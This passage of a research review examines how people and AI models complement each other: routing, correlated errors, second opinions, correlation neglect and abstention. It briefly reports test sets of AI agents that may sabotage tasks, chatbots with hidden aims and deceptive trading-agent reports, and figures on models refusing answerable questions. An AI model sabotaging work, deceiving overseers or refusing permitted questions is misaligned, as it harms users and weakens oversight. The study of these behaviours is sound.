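The AI was least confident on questions that people also got wrong. A rule that used people's answers only when the AI's confidence was very low would mostly pick questions people could not help with. A higher threshold would reach more of the 85, but would also replace more of the AI's right answers. Even the best threshold Xu and colleagues could find using the test results would have added only 0.6 points.

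The study was too small to tell whether the gain of 0.4 points was real. The researchers estimated that a test of this size would detect such a gain only about 5% of the time. The gap between 0.4 points and the 8.9 points available is much less likely to be due to chance.

Shi and colleagues tried many more rules across 260 set-ups, which combined different test sets, measures of confidence, ways of adjusting those measures, and pairings of people with AI models. For each set-up they took the routing rule that had done best in the test, which should make routing look more accurate than it is. Average accuracy was still 0.3 points below that of using only the people or only the AI, whichever was more accurate on each test set.

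Some rules helped a little. Over all 3,163 test questions, the best combination of unaided people and Sonnet was right on 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. The ceiling was 79.1%. The gains were larger on questions whose answers people could look up. On one such set, routing raised Sonnet's accuracy from 81.2% to 86.2%, half of the available improvement. Xu and colleagues gained 1.6 points on questions from the same source. The earlier fact-checking result seems to extend to similar factual tasks, but the gain depends on the AI. With Gemini, which was right on 89.2% of the questions in the October study, the best rule added only 0.4 points.

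No routing rule may be able to reach the full oracle ceiling. When a question has only two possible answers and two judges disagree, one of them must be right, even if both are guessing. Two people tossing coins would have an oracle ceiling of 75%. In the set of chatbot replies, people were right 46.1% of the time and Sonnet 53.4%. On a set of questions about whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, people scored 46.9% and Sonnet 46.6%. Judging by the accuracy figures, these two sets supplied about a third of all the test questions on which people could correct Sonnet. Many of those corrections may have been lucky guesses, which a routing rule would have no way to identify.

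The same problem affects the largest potential gain on any test set in the study by Xu and colleagues. On transcripts of AI agents that might be sabotaging their work, choosing perfectly between the human and AI judgments would have raised accuracy by 22 points. But people were right on only 14 of the 27 transcripts that the AI misjudged, about as many as they would have gotten right by guessing at random.

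### Where people had a real advantage

Other disagreements followed a pattern. In conversations where a chatbot might have been pursuing a hidden aim, people scored 83.3% and GPT-5-mini scored 81.7%. People detected manipulative conversation that the AI missed, while the AI detected technical threats that people missed. Picking the correct answer whenever they disagreed would have scored 93.3%. The test had only 60 such conversations, and each side was right on just six or seven that the other got wrong, so this difference in skills needs confirming on a larger set.

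Shi and colleagues found clearer advantages in three of their test sets:

- On requests to a household robot that named specific objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while the reverse happened on two. People were also more likely to refuse safe tasks, and were wrong on 15 that Sonnet correctly accepted and right on one that it refused.
- In reports by a simulated trading agent, Sonnet wrongly called 31 honest reports deceptive that people judged correctly. People made the opposite mistake on two honest reports and missed four deceptive ones that Sonnet caught.
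- On questions about different cultures, each with several proposed answers to mark true or false, people often corrected Sonnet when it had marked more than one answer true. They were right on 96 of these questions that Sonnet got wrong, and wrong on 23 that it got right.

Using people's answers for all the robot requests would have corrected 49 of Sonnet's errors and introduced 17 new ones. If accepting an unsafe request does more harm than refusing a safe one, the net gain of 32 understates the benefit. The user had a good fallback here, so knowing where the AI erred could have been valuable.

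Confidence was a poor guide to these cases because the AI was often consistently wrong. One rule measured Sonnet's confidence by asking it each question five times. On 39 of the unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer every time, so the rule kept that answer even though people had the right one. In three test sets about safety and deception, this rule and two others based on a question's content all missed the same available human corrections, about 59% of the total. In the other five sets, only 3% or 4% were missed by all three.

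Results on the cultural questions suggest that a visible sign of error can work better than confidence for deciding when to use people's answers. Nearly all of these questions had exactly one true answer, so an AI that marked several as true was probably wrong. Using people's answers whenever Sonnet marked several would have gained 73 right answers, or six percentage points. The same rule would have gained 150 for Gemini, or 12 points. The best confidence-based rules gained between one and a half and just over three points on the same questions. Telling the models that usually only one answer is true might fix many of the same errors without involving people.

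Shi and colleagues found these patterns by examining the answers afterward and did not test them on new questions. Like the patterns they took from the earlier study, these may not hold for other test sets or models.

### When help spreads the AI's errors

If people are too weak to correct an AI, one response is to help them. Xu and colleagues showed 46 people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to each low-confidence question, with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's.

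Most of this improvement came on questions the AI got right, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. Where the AI was wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance (p = .213), and they adopted a suggestion 61% of the time. With majority voting, the highest accuracy possible from choosing perfectly between people's answers and the AI's fell from 53.3% to 51.6%, so people's improved accuracy did not make them more useful as a check on the AI.

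Shi and colleagues found a less favourable pattern. One group saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons. Another worked through smaller questions set by Gemini, with most answers already filled in. The table compares each group with unaided people. The correctable shares and ceilings with help are calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Without help → with help | Sonnet's candidate answers | Gemini's smaller questions |
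|---|---|---|
| People right overall | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| People right where that AI was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Correctable share | 12.7% → 7.1% | 13.2% → 8.0% |
| Oracle ceiling | 78.0% → 72.4% | 76.6% → 71.4% |

People who worked with Gemini's smaller questions were two points more accurate than unaided people, but they could correct far fewer of Gemini's errors. Anyone looking only at overall accuracy would have concluded that the help worked.

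The candidate answers appeared in random order and without Sonnet's confidence, so raters could not just follow the one it preferred. They seem to have found its reasons persuasive instead. On questions about deceptive messages, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another candidate was right, only 11% of raters who chose a candidate chose the right one. In one case, three unaided raters correctly judged a trading agent's report to be honest. All three raters who saw Sonnet's candidates called it deceptive, though with less confidence than the unaided raters had in their answer.

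Gemini's smaller questions left people little to contribute. On the cultural questions, Gemini had filled in 96% of the answers and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so people were mostly reviewing its work.

The size of the harm is uncertain because Shi and colleagues collected the groups' answers in separate rounds and cannot show that they assigned people at random. On the robot requests, only 11 people supplied all the unaided answers. On two of the test sets, the models also had web search when answering alone but not when helping people. The lack of search may explain much of the 26-point fall in accuracy on the factual questions among people who saw Sonnet's candidates. But accuracy also fell from 89.7% to between 81% and 85% on unsafe robot requests, where search should matter little. In the earlier fact-checking experiment, people likewise corrected fewer of the AI's errors after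 seeing its reasoning and verdicts.

Xu and colleagues saw no such fall, perhaps because they offered help only where the AI was unsure. In those cases, its second suggestion may have been right more often and its explanations may have been less convincing. Help can also be useful when people are much weaker than the AI. On questions about when laws or medical guidance should treat groups differently, unaided people scored 37.9%, while both models scored above 70%. Both kinds of help raised people's accuracy by more than 30 percentage points.

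People who review cases with an AI's help do not always copy its mistakes. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether legal cases met a list of requirements. Working alone, they were less accurate than the AI on every requirement. With its recommendations, they generally outperformed both the AI and unaided people and caught most of the AI's errors. Checking one requirement at a time may have made those errors easier to see, but the comparison with other tasks is too rough to show this.

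### Using another AI instead of people

A second AI model would be cheaper than three human raters, and Gemini was about as accurate as the people in the October study. But Gemini's errors overlapped with Sonnet's more than the people's errors did. The correlation between errors was 0.60 for the two models and 0.41 for people and either model, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means errors on exactly the same questions.

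Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to separate the effect of overlap from that of accuracy. If two judges are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

On the test questions, Sonnet was wrong 33.0% of the time, Gemini 35.1% and people 35.4%. For Sonnet and Gemini, the formula gives 11.6% from their error rates plus 13.5% from the correlation, so both were wrong on about 25% of the questions. For Sonnet and people, it gives 11.7% plus 9.2%, or about 21%. Although people were slightly less accurate than Gemini, a perfect choice between their answers and Sonnet's would gain four points more than a perfect choice between Gemini's and Sonnet's. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight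 test sets.

Choosing an AI model that is less similar may not close this gap. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims. With one method of reading the models' judgements, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. More capable models may also help less than their accuracy suggests, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both report that such models' errors overlap more.

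Adding models can make it much more likely that at least one has the right answer. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 15 in a group of leading models were wrong on only about 3% of questions. But on one set of questions, choosing among them achieved an estimated 9% of the possible gain, with a margin of error that included zero, and on another it lowered accuracy.

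## Second opinions in quiz teams and forecasting

A user who distrusts an AI's answer but has no better one can ask another person or another AI, and must then decide whom to believe. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied this decision among experienced quiz players whose teams each had two AI advisers. The players often couldn't answer a question themselves, but they were good at picking out the right answer when an AI offered it.

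### Quiz teams with two AI advisers

The 23 players formed nine teams and played 24 matches. Each team chose its two advisers from a pool of AIs built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Teams could learn how good each AI was only by playing with it. For each question, the team first agreed on an answer without help. It then saw both AIs' answers, with confidence scores and explanations, and could keep its own answer, adopt one of theirs or give a new one.

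| | Right |
|---|---|
| Team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| At least one of the two AIs | 77.6% |
| Team's first answer or at least one AI | 81.2% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

On just 3.6% of questions (81.2% minus 77.6%), the players' first answer was right and both AIs were wrong. The players contributed much more by choosing among answers, as their final answers were 22 points more accurate than those of a randomly picked adviser. Their final accuracy slightly exceeded the oracle ceiling of 81.2%, presumably because discussing the advice sometimes led to an answer that nobody had given. Grading differences may also explain some of the excess, since people graded the teams' answers and a program graded the AIs'.

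Someone who can't recall a composer's name may still recognise it when an AI suggests it. Gor and colleagues used recordings of the matches to see how teams chose when they revised an answer and the AIs disagreed. In three-quarters of these cases, the players relied on what they knew about the subject and were right 91% of the time. They went by the AIs' confidence scores in 11 cases and were right in only six. For example, one AI was 93% confident that the element midway between boron and fluorine was carbon, while the other was 87% confident in the right answer, nitrogen. These success rates exclude questions on which neither the team nor an AI had the right answer.

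The players knew a lot about quiz subjects, and the question writers had tried to write questions on which people and AIs would have different strengths. A user who knows nothing about a subject would find it harder to choose.

In another part of the game, any player or AI could interrupt a question to answer it. A wrong interruption lost the team five points and barred all its members from answering that question. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game, and did so more often on topics where the AIs were weak, such as music. The researchers estimated that muting earned eight of the nine teams more points than leaving their AIs active would have. Muting works like abstention, so a team could benefit from knowing an AI's weak topics even if its own players were weak on them too. A muted AI still gave advice when the team answered together, because players could check its answer before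 using it.

### When an adviser confirms a wrong answer

Gor and colleagues report that teams failed to adopt an AI's right answer in 3.9% of the cases in which their own first answer was wrong (39 of 998), and gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one in 1.7% of the cases in which their first answer was right (11 of 666). They describe the 3.9% as a share of opportunities for help, but the 998 cases seem to include those in which neither AI had the right answer. They also report that teams adopted a right AI answer 94.4% of the time, which implies about 700 real opportunities, of which teams missed 5.6%. The counts need some caution, since 998 and 666 add up to more than the 1,440 decisions they say they recorded.

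Teams did much worse when one AI repeated their wrong answer and the other gave the right one. They failed to take the right answer in 20 of 31 such cases, or 64.5%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 47% and 79%. Still, these 31 cases account for half of the help that teams missed. Teams that had been confident in their first answer failed to take the right one in 17 of 21 cases, compared with 3 of 10 for unsure teams.

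Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But it was usually sensible to keep an answer that an AI agreed with. By the paper's counts, at least one AI agreed with 604 of the teams' right first answers and only 31 of their wrong ones. Agreement was a good sign that an answer was right because quiz questions have many possible wrong answers, so a team and an AI that are both wrong will seldom give the same one.

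### Second opinions on film reviews

When a question has only two possible answers, two judges who are both wrong always agree, so agreement is weaker evidence. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked 428 online workers to decide whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. Everyone saw advice from an AI that was right on 15 of the 20. Three of the four groups also saw another worker's judgement of every review. These second opinions came from workers who had agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews.

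People who saw a second opinion followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers but also fewer of its right ones, and their accuracy did not detectably change. A second opinion that contradicted the AI made people less likely to follow its right and wrong answers by nearly the same amount. In the paper's regression estimates for a typical participant and review, people followed the AI's right answers 87% of the time without a second opinion and 67% of the time when a worker who usually agreed with the AI contradicted it. For the AI's wrong answers, the figures were 79% and 55%.

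Some of the second opinions were also poor. The AI was right on 75% of the reviews, so anyone who agreed with it on only 30% must have been wrong on at least 45%. Those workers made mistakes on reviews the AI got right, but they were too inaccurate for this difference to help much.

The participants had little basis for choosing between their advisers. The median participant finished all 20 reviews, at least 5,600 words, in about three minutes, so most of them cannot have read closely. But the quiz players discussed each answer and used their knowledge to judge the advice. The film-review experiment is therefore better evidence about people who skim than about people who try to work out which adviser is right.

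In a second experiment with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI. The label made no significant difference. In two of the four groups with second opinions, people were significantly less accurate than those who had only the first AI.

A third experiment, with 336 people, offered second opinions only on request. The researchers compared people who asked at least once with similar people who had no second opinions. Those who asked followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers without rejecting significantly more of its right ones, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. Because participants chose whether to ask, some of the difference may be due to the kind of people who asked rather than to the second opinions.

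### How accuracy and overlap trade off

In 2022, Steyvers and colleagues proposed a model for combining a person's confidence with an AI's. According to *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, the model implies conditions under which a person and an AI together outperform a group of only people or only AIs. A simpler case shows why both accuracy and correlation matter.

Suppose two judges estimate the same number, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. The better judge's typical error is σ₁, the weaker judge's is σ₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The most accurate weighted average of their estimates gives the weaker judge a positive weight only if:

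ρ < σ₁/σ₂

If the weaker judge's errors are 1.5 times as large, the correlation between the two judges' errors must be below 0.67 for the weaker judge's estimate to deserve any weight. A simple average outperforms the better judge only if (σ₂/σ₁)² + 2ρ(σ₂/σ₁) < 3, which in this example requires a correlation below 0.25. If the judges are equally accurate, averaging helps at any correlation below 1. A weaker second judge can therefore still be useful, but the weaker the judge is, the less its errors can overlap with the first judge's.

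### Counting the same evidence twice

The best weights depend on how much the two judges overlap, which users seldom know. Amin and colleagues calculate what happens when a person ignores the overlap entirely, a mistake they call correlation neglect.

In the model, a person estimates an unknown number, such as the year an undated page was written, and the loss is the squared error. The person starts with general knowledge of precision τ₀, has their own evidence of precision τ_H and then receives the AI's estimate, which has precision τ_A. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so higher precision means better information.

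The person and the AI both draw on a common pool of small clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. It ranges from 0 to 1, or only up to τ_H/τ_A if the AI has more clues than the person, because they can't share more clues than the person has.

Working alone, the person has an expected loss of 1/(τ₀ + τ_H). A person who takes the AI's advice and treats all its clues as new has an expected loss of:

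loss = 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first part is what the loss would be if the AI's clues were all new, and the second is the penalty for overlap. The table gives the expected loss when all three precisions equal 1.

| Overlap (λ) | Person alone | With advice, allowing for overlap | With advice, ignoring overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
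| 0.75 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.556 |

Once the overlap exceeds 0.75, a person who ignores the overlap does worse with advice than without it. At an overlap of 1, the AI has exactly the same clues as the person, so its advice adds nothing. The person should weight general knowledge and the clues equally, but someone who counts the clues twice gives them two-thirds of the weight and so relies too little on general knowledge.

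A weaker AI starts to do harm at a lower overlap. Advice helps a person who ignores overlap only if τ_A > (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1). If the AI's precision is 0.5 instead of 1, the overlap above which its advice does harm falls from 0.75 to 0.625. Advice helps at any overlap below 0.5, however weak the AI is.

The same arithmetic applies when someone who already has one AI's estimate asks a second AI. If both models learned from much the same documents, most of the second model's clues may be ones the first model already had, so the models' agreement should add little confidence.

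### How much trust is best

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* extends the model to questions with two possible answers, where double counting is often less harmful. If the person and the AI have equally strong evidence and the person trusts the AI fully, advice helps at any overlap below 1, even if the person ignores the overlap. Counting a clue twice makes the person too sure of an answer, but it changes the decision only when the double-counted clue outweighs better evidence for the other answer.

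A weak AI can still do harm. The paper represents trust by a number, β, that multiplies the weight the person gives to the AI's evidence. A weak enough AI makes a person who ignores overlap less accurate whenever λ > 1 − β/2. That limit is 0.5 at full trust (β = 1) and 0.75 at half trust (β = 0.5). Trusting the AI less therefore helps protect against a weak adviser that repeats what the person already knows. But it also gives good advice too little weight, so the best level of trust depends on the adviser.

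The researchers tested the model on 2,199 answers to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People were right 61.2% of the time alone and 82.4% with an AI, yet they gave the AI's evidence only about 0.285 of the weight it deserved. At that level of trust, a weak AI would do harm only if the overlap exceeded about 0.86. The estimated overlap was far lower, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. In this experiment, people lost more accuracy by underusing the AI than by counting evidence twice.

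The estimates varied by subject, from about 0.20 in mathematics to almost zero in moral reasoning. They measure shared evidence, so they are not directly comparable with Shi and colleagues' correlation of 0.41 between human and AI errors. The data could not show precisely how much of the overlap people noticed, but they ruled out that people ignored it completely.

### Asking a forecasting model to disagree

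*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* considers a person who does not know how accurate an AI is on a task. If the AI's errors tend to run in the opposite direction from the person's, and its estimates track the truth at least slightly, giving those estimates a small weight will reduce the person's average error. If the errors tend to run in the same direction, the person can be sure of a benefit only when the AI is informative enough, and their own estimate uncertain enough, to outweigh the overlap in their errors.

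The paper then measured how closely human and AI errors were correlated in real forecasts. The correlation between expert forecasters' errors and GPT-5's was 0.963 on 181 questions from ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events and data. For predictions of the results of 43 social-science survey experiments, the correlation between people's errors and GPT-5-mini's was 0.216.

The higher figure probably exaggerates how much people and GPT-5 reasoned alike, because both forecasters' errors on a yes-or-no event depend on the same outcome, which may be impossible to foresee. Two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief.

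The human forecasts on ForecastBench had a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice the 0.25 that always answering 50% would give. When the researchers told GPT-5 to give a deliberately unreasonable forecast, its error fell from 0.451 to 0.216. These results suggest a problem with the sample or the scoring, so the survey experiments are better evidence.

Of the prompts meant to produce more useful disagreement, only the instruction to be unreasonable made the correlation negative, changing it from 0.216 to −0.338 on the survey experiments. It also raised the squared error of GPT-5-mini's own predictions from 0.0285 to 0.0351. Yet these worse predictions were more useful as a second opinion, because combining them with the human predictions reduced the squared error by about 6%, compared with 3% for GPT-5-mini's ordinary predictions.

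Other prompts had little effect on the correlation. On ForecastBench, it stayed above 0.96 when the researchers withheld background information from GPT-5 or asked it to reason differently from its first attempt or from a human forecaster. The model may still rely on the same knowledge when it argues differently.

The best weights for one topic may not work well for another. For experiments on attitudes to immigration, weights fitted to other topics gave about six times the squared error of weights fitted to that topic.

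### Finding an adviser that errs differently

Ruth may be able to use disagreements between two AIs to decide which damaged entries to leave blank, even if she cannot tell which AI is right. Suppose a second AI also reads 55% of the 200 damaged entries correctly, and a blank still counts as 0.20 of an error. The table compares a second AI whose errors are unrelated to the first AI's with one that often makes the same mistakes.

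| Of 200 damaged entries | Unrelated errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both AIs give the same right reading | 60 | 80 |
| Both AIs give the same wrong reading | 0 | 40 |
| The AIs give different readings | 140 | 80 |
| Loss if Ruth accepts agreed readings and leaves the rest blank | 28 | 56 |
| Loss if Ruth leaves every entry blank | 40 | 40 |

The two AIs are equally accurate whether or not their errors overlap. If the errors are unrelated, the second AI saves Ruth 12 units, less whatever it costs to run, even though she never has to judge a reading herself. If they overlap, a third of the agreed readings are wrong. Ruth does better to leave an entry blank when the chance of error is above 20%, so she should leave every damaged entry blank, and the second AI is worth nothing to her.

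Choosing a second AI from a different company may not be enough, because the errors of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini have a correlation of 0.60. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss, which could make an AI a better adviser even if its own accuracy did not improve.

A different method could also help, such as a program that ignores the handwriting and looks for the same family in earlier registers. A handwriting specialist has different training but still has to read the same faint ink, just as a second radiologist looks at the same mammogram. An ultraviolet photograph provides new evidence because it may reveal strokes that nobody could see before, and even the AI that misread the page might then read it correctly.

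## Language models that decline to answer

Ruth can leave a damaged entry blank if she knows that the AI misreads such pages. The AI could also leave it blank for her. Language models sometimes abstain in this way by replying that they do not know. Users then don't have to learn where the model fails, but they still need to get an answer from somewhere else.

### Fewer refusals, more wrong answers

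*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, by Zhou, Schellaert, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in September 2024. It examined how errors changed as developers made models bigger and refined them with methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards replies that people rate highly. According to OODA Loop's *Bigger AI chatbots more inclined to spew nonsense*, the bigger, more refined models were right more often, but a larger share of their remaining replies were wrong answers rather than refusals or evasions.

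Zhou and colleagues also checked whether models erred on the questions that people find hard, but difficulty was a poor guide to where the errors were. Users therefore could not simply trust the answers to easy questions and check only the answers to hard ones. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher who commented on the paper for Science Media Centre Spain, summarised the finding as better performance on difficult tasks but less reliability on simpler questions.

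In AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert concludes that user supervision does not solve this problem, because people rely on the models too much and fail to recognise wrong results at different levels of difficulty. A refusal would have protected these people from the errors they missed.

Those models are several generations old, and guessing no longer rises steadily with ability. Today's leading models differ greatly in how often they guess.

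### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with a set of factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The original version had 6,000 questions (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The current one has 3,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as a date or a name. The model cannot search the web, and its instructions state that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

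The company then calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, which is nearly the same fraction that rose in the 2024 study. The table applies four recent rates to a user who asks 100 questions, 30 of which the model cannot answer correctly. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it replies, and each model was on its highest setting.

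| Model and effort setting | Date | Rate | Wrong answers on the 30 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | November 2026 | 59% | about 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | October 2026 | 50% | 15 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | October 2026 | 11% | about 3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | October 2026 | 4% | about 1 |

The first rate comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the other three from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

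A model can become less prone to guessing without answering fewer questions correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The rate later rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that such progress is easy to lose.

The rates also depend on the questions. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 15% on the earlier set, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and 4% on the current one. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell only from 51% to 50%. For the current set, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and revised ambiguous ones. A user's own questions may differ from both sets, and a model that can search the web will have fewer occasions to guess.

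### The price of a blank

Many tests count only right answers, which rewards guessing, since a guess may be right and a blank never is. AA-Omniscience also reports a net score, which adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for a refusal or a partly correct answer:

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

Under this rule, a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold suits a user for whom a blank is half as bad as an error. For Ruth, a blank was 0.20 times as bad as an error, so her threshold was 80%.

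Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model refusing every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested, because most models gave more wrong answers than right ones. It would also have a hallucination rate of 0%, so that rate means little without the model's accuracy.

The next table combines the two for three of the models. Accuracy for Claude Opus 5.5 is calculated from its net score of 48 and its rate of 50%. The last three rows give the total loss per 100 questions if each error adds 1 and a partly correct answer is no better than a blank.

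| Per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 48 | 58 | 65 |
| Wrong | 2 | 5 | 17 |
| Declined or partly right | 50 | 37 | 17 |
| Loss if a blank costs 0.05 | 5 | 6 | 18 |
| Loss if a blank costs 0.20 | 12 | 12 | 21 |
| Loss if a blank costs 0.80 | 42 | 35 | 31 |

Argon leaves half the questions unanswered, but it is the best choice for someone who can look up a missing fact in a minute. Someone who must act at once, and for whom a blank is nearly as bad as an error, does better with Opus, which makes 17 errors. Carbon has the smallest loss when a blank is between about 0.20 and 0.64 times as bad as an error. No single rate of guessing is best for everyone, because how bad a blank is depends on how long the user can wait and what other sources they have.

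### How people take a refusal

A refusal at least prevents a false belief. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which an AI-generated persona made up answers to 52% of the questions it had no basis for answering. Users accepted these false answers more than half the time.

Beyond that, the value of a refusal varies between users. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes interviews with users of AVA, an AI system for research on policy and development. One found "I don't know" a very useful reply and called it "half of the answer to what I am looking for". Another said that if such replies kept coming, "I'm just going to go and use Google." For a user with another source ready, a refusal is a short delay. A researcher may even learn from it that the collection AVA searches has nothing on the subject.

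People dislike refusals even when the alternative is a wrong answer. Nahar and colleagues showed 599 people 18 exchanges each with an AI that never refused, refused occasionally or refused often. Participants were most satisfied with right answers, then wrong answers, then refusals, although they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones. Giving a reason, such as conflicting information, made occasional refusals more acceptable, but not frequent ones.

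The experiment measured satisfaction, so it does not show that people would have been better off with the wrong answers. But developers who train models on users' ratings could end up rewarding guesses. If an AI declines to answer when it is unsure, the answers it does give should be more reliable, yet participants did not rate answers from the refusing systems as more accurate.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel et al., 2026) measured how people used an AI's advice when it sometimes declined to give any. Participants made a series of personal-finance decisions. The AI advised one group on every decision, but withheld advice from the other group on some decisions chosen at random. The advice was always sound, and participants never learned whether they had decided well.

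People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice from the AI that sometimes stayed silent. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the silences reducing the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own opinion. People who considered themselves less knowledgeable tended to accept less, though this effect was less clear. If it is real, abstention can leave users who decide poorly on their own with no help on some decisions and make them less likely to use good advice on the others. However, people rated their own knowledge, and some who felt like experts may have been no better at deciding alone than the rest.

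### Telling people that the AI has deferred

Designers of systems that abstain often assume that people will handle the leftover cases as they would without an AI. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this with photographs from camera traps, which take a picture when something moves nearby. About seven in ten such photographs from the Serengeti contain no animal, so the researchers built an AI to filter out the empty ones and defer to people when it was unsure. It deferred on about 1% of the photographs. Its guesses were right for 57.7% of those and 97.8% of the rest.

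The researchers then asked 198 online participants to judge whether 80 of the deferred photographs contained an animal. They chose the 80 so that the AI's guess was right on exactly half. Each participant saw 20 photographs with each of four messages. The messages differed in whether they mentioned that the AI had deferred and whether they included its prediction. The two figures in the right-hand column are calculated from averages in the paper.

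| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling people only that the AI had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points (p < .001). Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants took the message as a sign that the picture was difficult and looked more carefully, but the study did not record how long anyone looked. Showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy overall (p = .003).

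The harm arose because people also struggled with the photographs the AI got wrong. Without seeing its prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs the AI got right but only 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is what guessing would achieve. When they saw the prediction with no mention of deferral, their accuracy rose by 5.1 points on the photographs the AI got right and fell by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. People already agreed with most of the AI's correct predictions, so its advice had less potential to help them than to mislead them.

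The participants were also only slightly more accurate than the AI. The paper compares their 61.9% with 50% for the AI alone, but the AI scored 50% only because of how the researchers chose the pictures. On the full set of deferred photographs, where the AI is right 57.7% of the time, people who didn't see its prediction would be right on roughly 60%. Handing over these photographs without a suitable message might therefore improve accuracy very little for the hours people spend on them.

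Bondi and colleagues do not expect the same messages to help everywhere, and in medicine a similar message has had a harmful side effect. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias*, Jabbour, Fouhey and Banovic (2025) compared clinicians' decisions without an AI, with an AI that always answered, and with an AI that announced when it was abstaining. Abstention undid part of the harm from inaccurate predictions. But when the AI abstained, clinicians missed more conditions and undertreated patients, especially if they had not used AI in their practice. The abstention may have misled them into believing that nothing was wrong, because the AI had given no warning.

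### Refusing too often

A model can also decline questions that it would have answered correctly, and its refusal rate alone does not show how often this happens. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, GPT-oss-20B, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined between 49% and 56% of the questions. Refusing this often makes the models less useful, but some of the refusals may have prevented wrong answers.

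Declining to answer can prevent many errors without reducing the number of acceptable answers. In the same test, two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of the questions. Llama declined about 31% and was wrong on 30.0%, while Gemma declined under 3% and was wrong nearly twice as often, on 58.7%.

In a test cited by Nahar and colleagues, the much larger Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest hallucination rate but refused 56.77% of the answerable questions. This figure does not measure how many right answers were lost, because the model may not have known the answers to some of the questions it refused.

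*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) measured the loss more directly. The researchers took two-answer questions on which models had chosen "Unknown" and asked them again without that option. The models then answered correctly about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers asked why the models had abstained, the reason given was nearly always that the question was unanswerable, so the stated reasons did not indicate whether the models could have answered.

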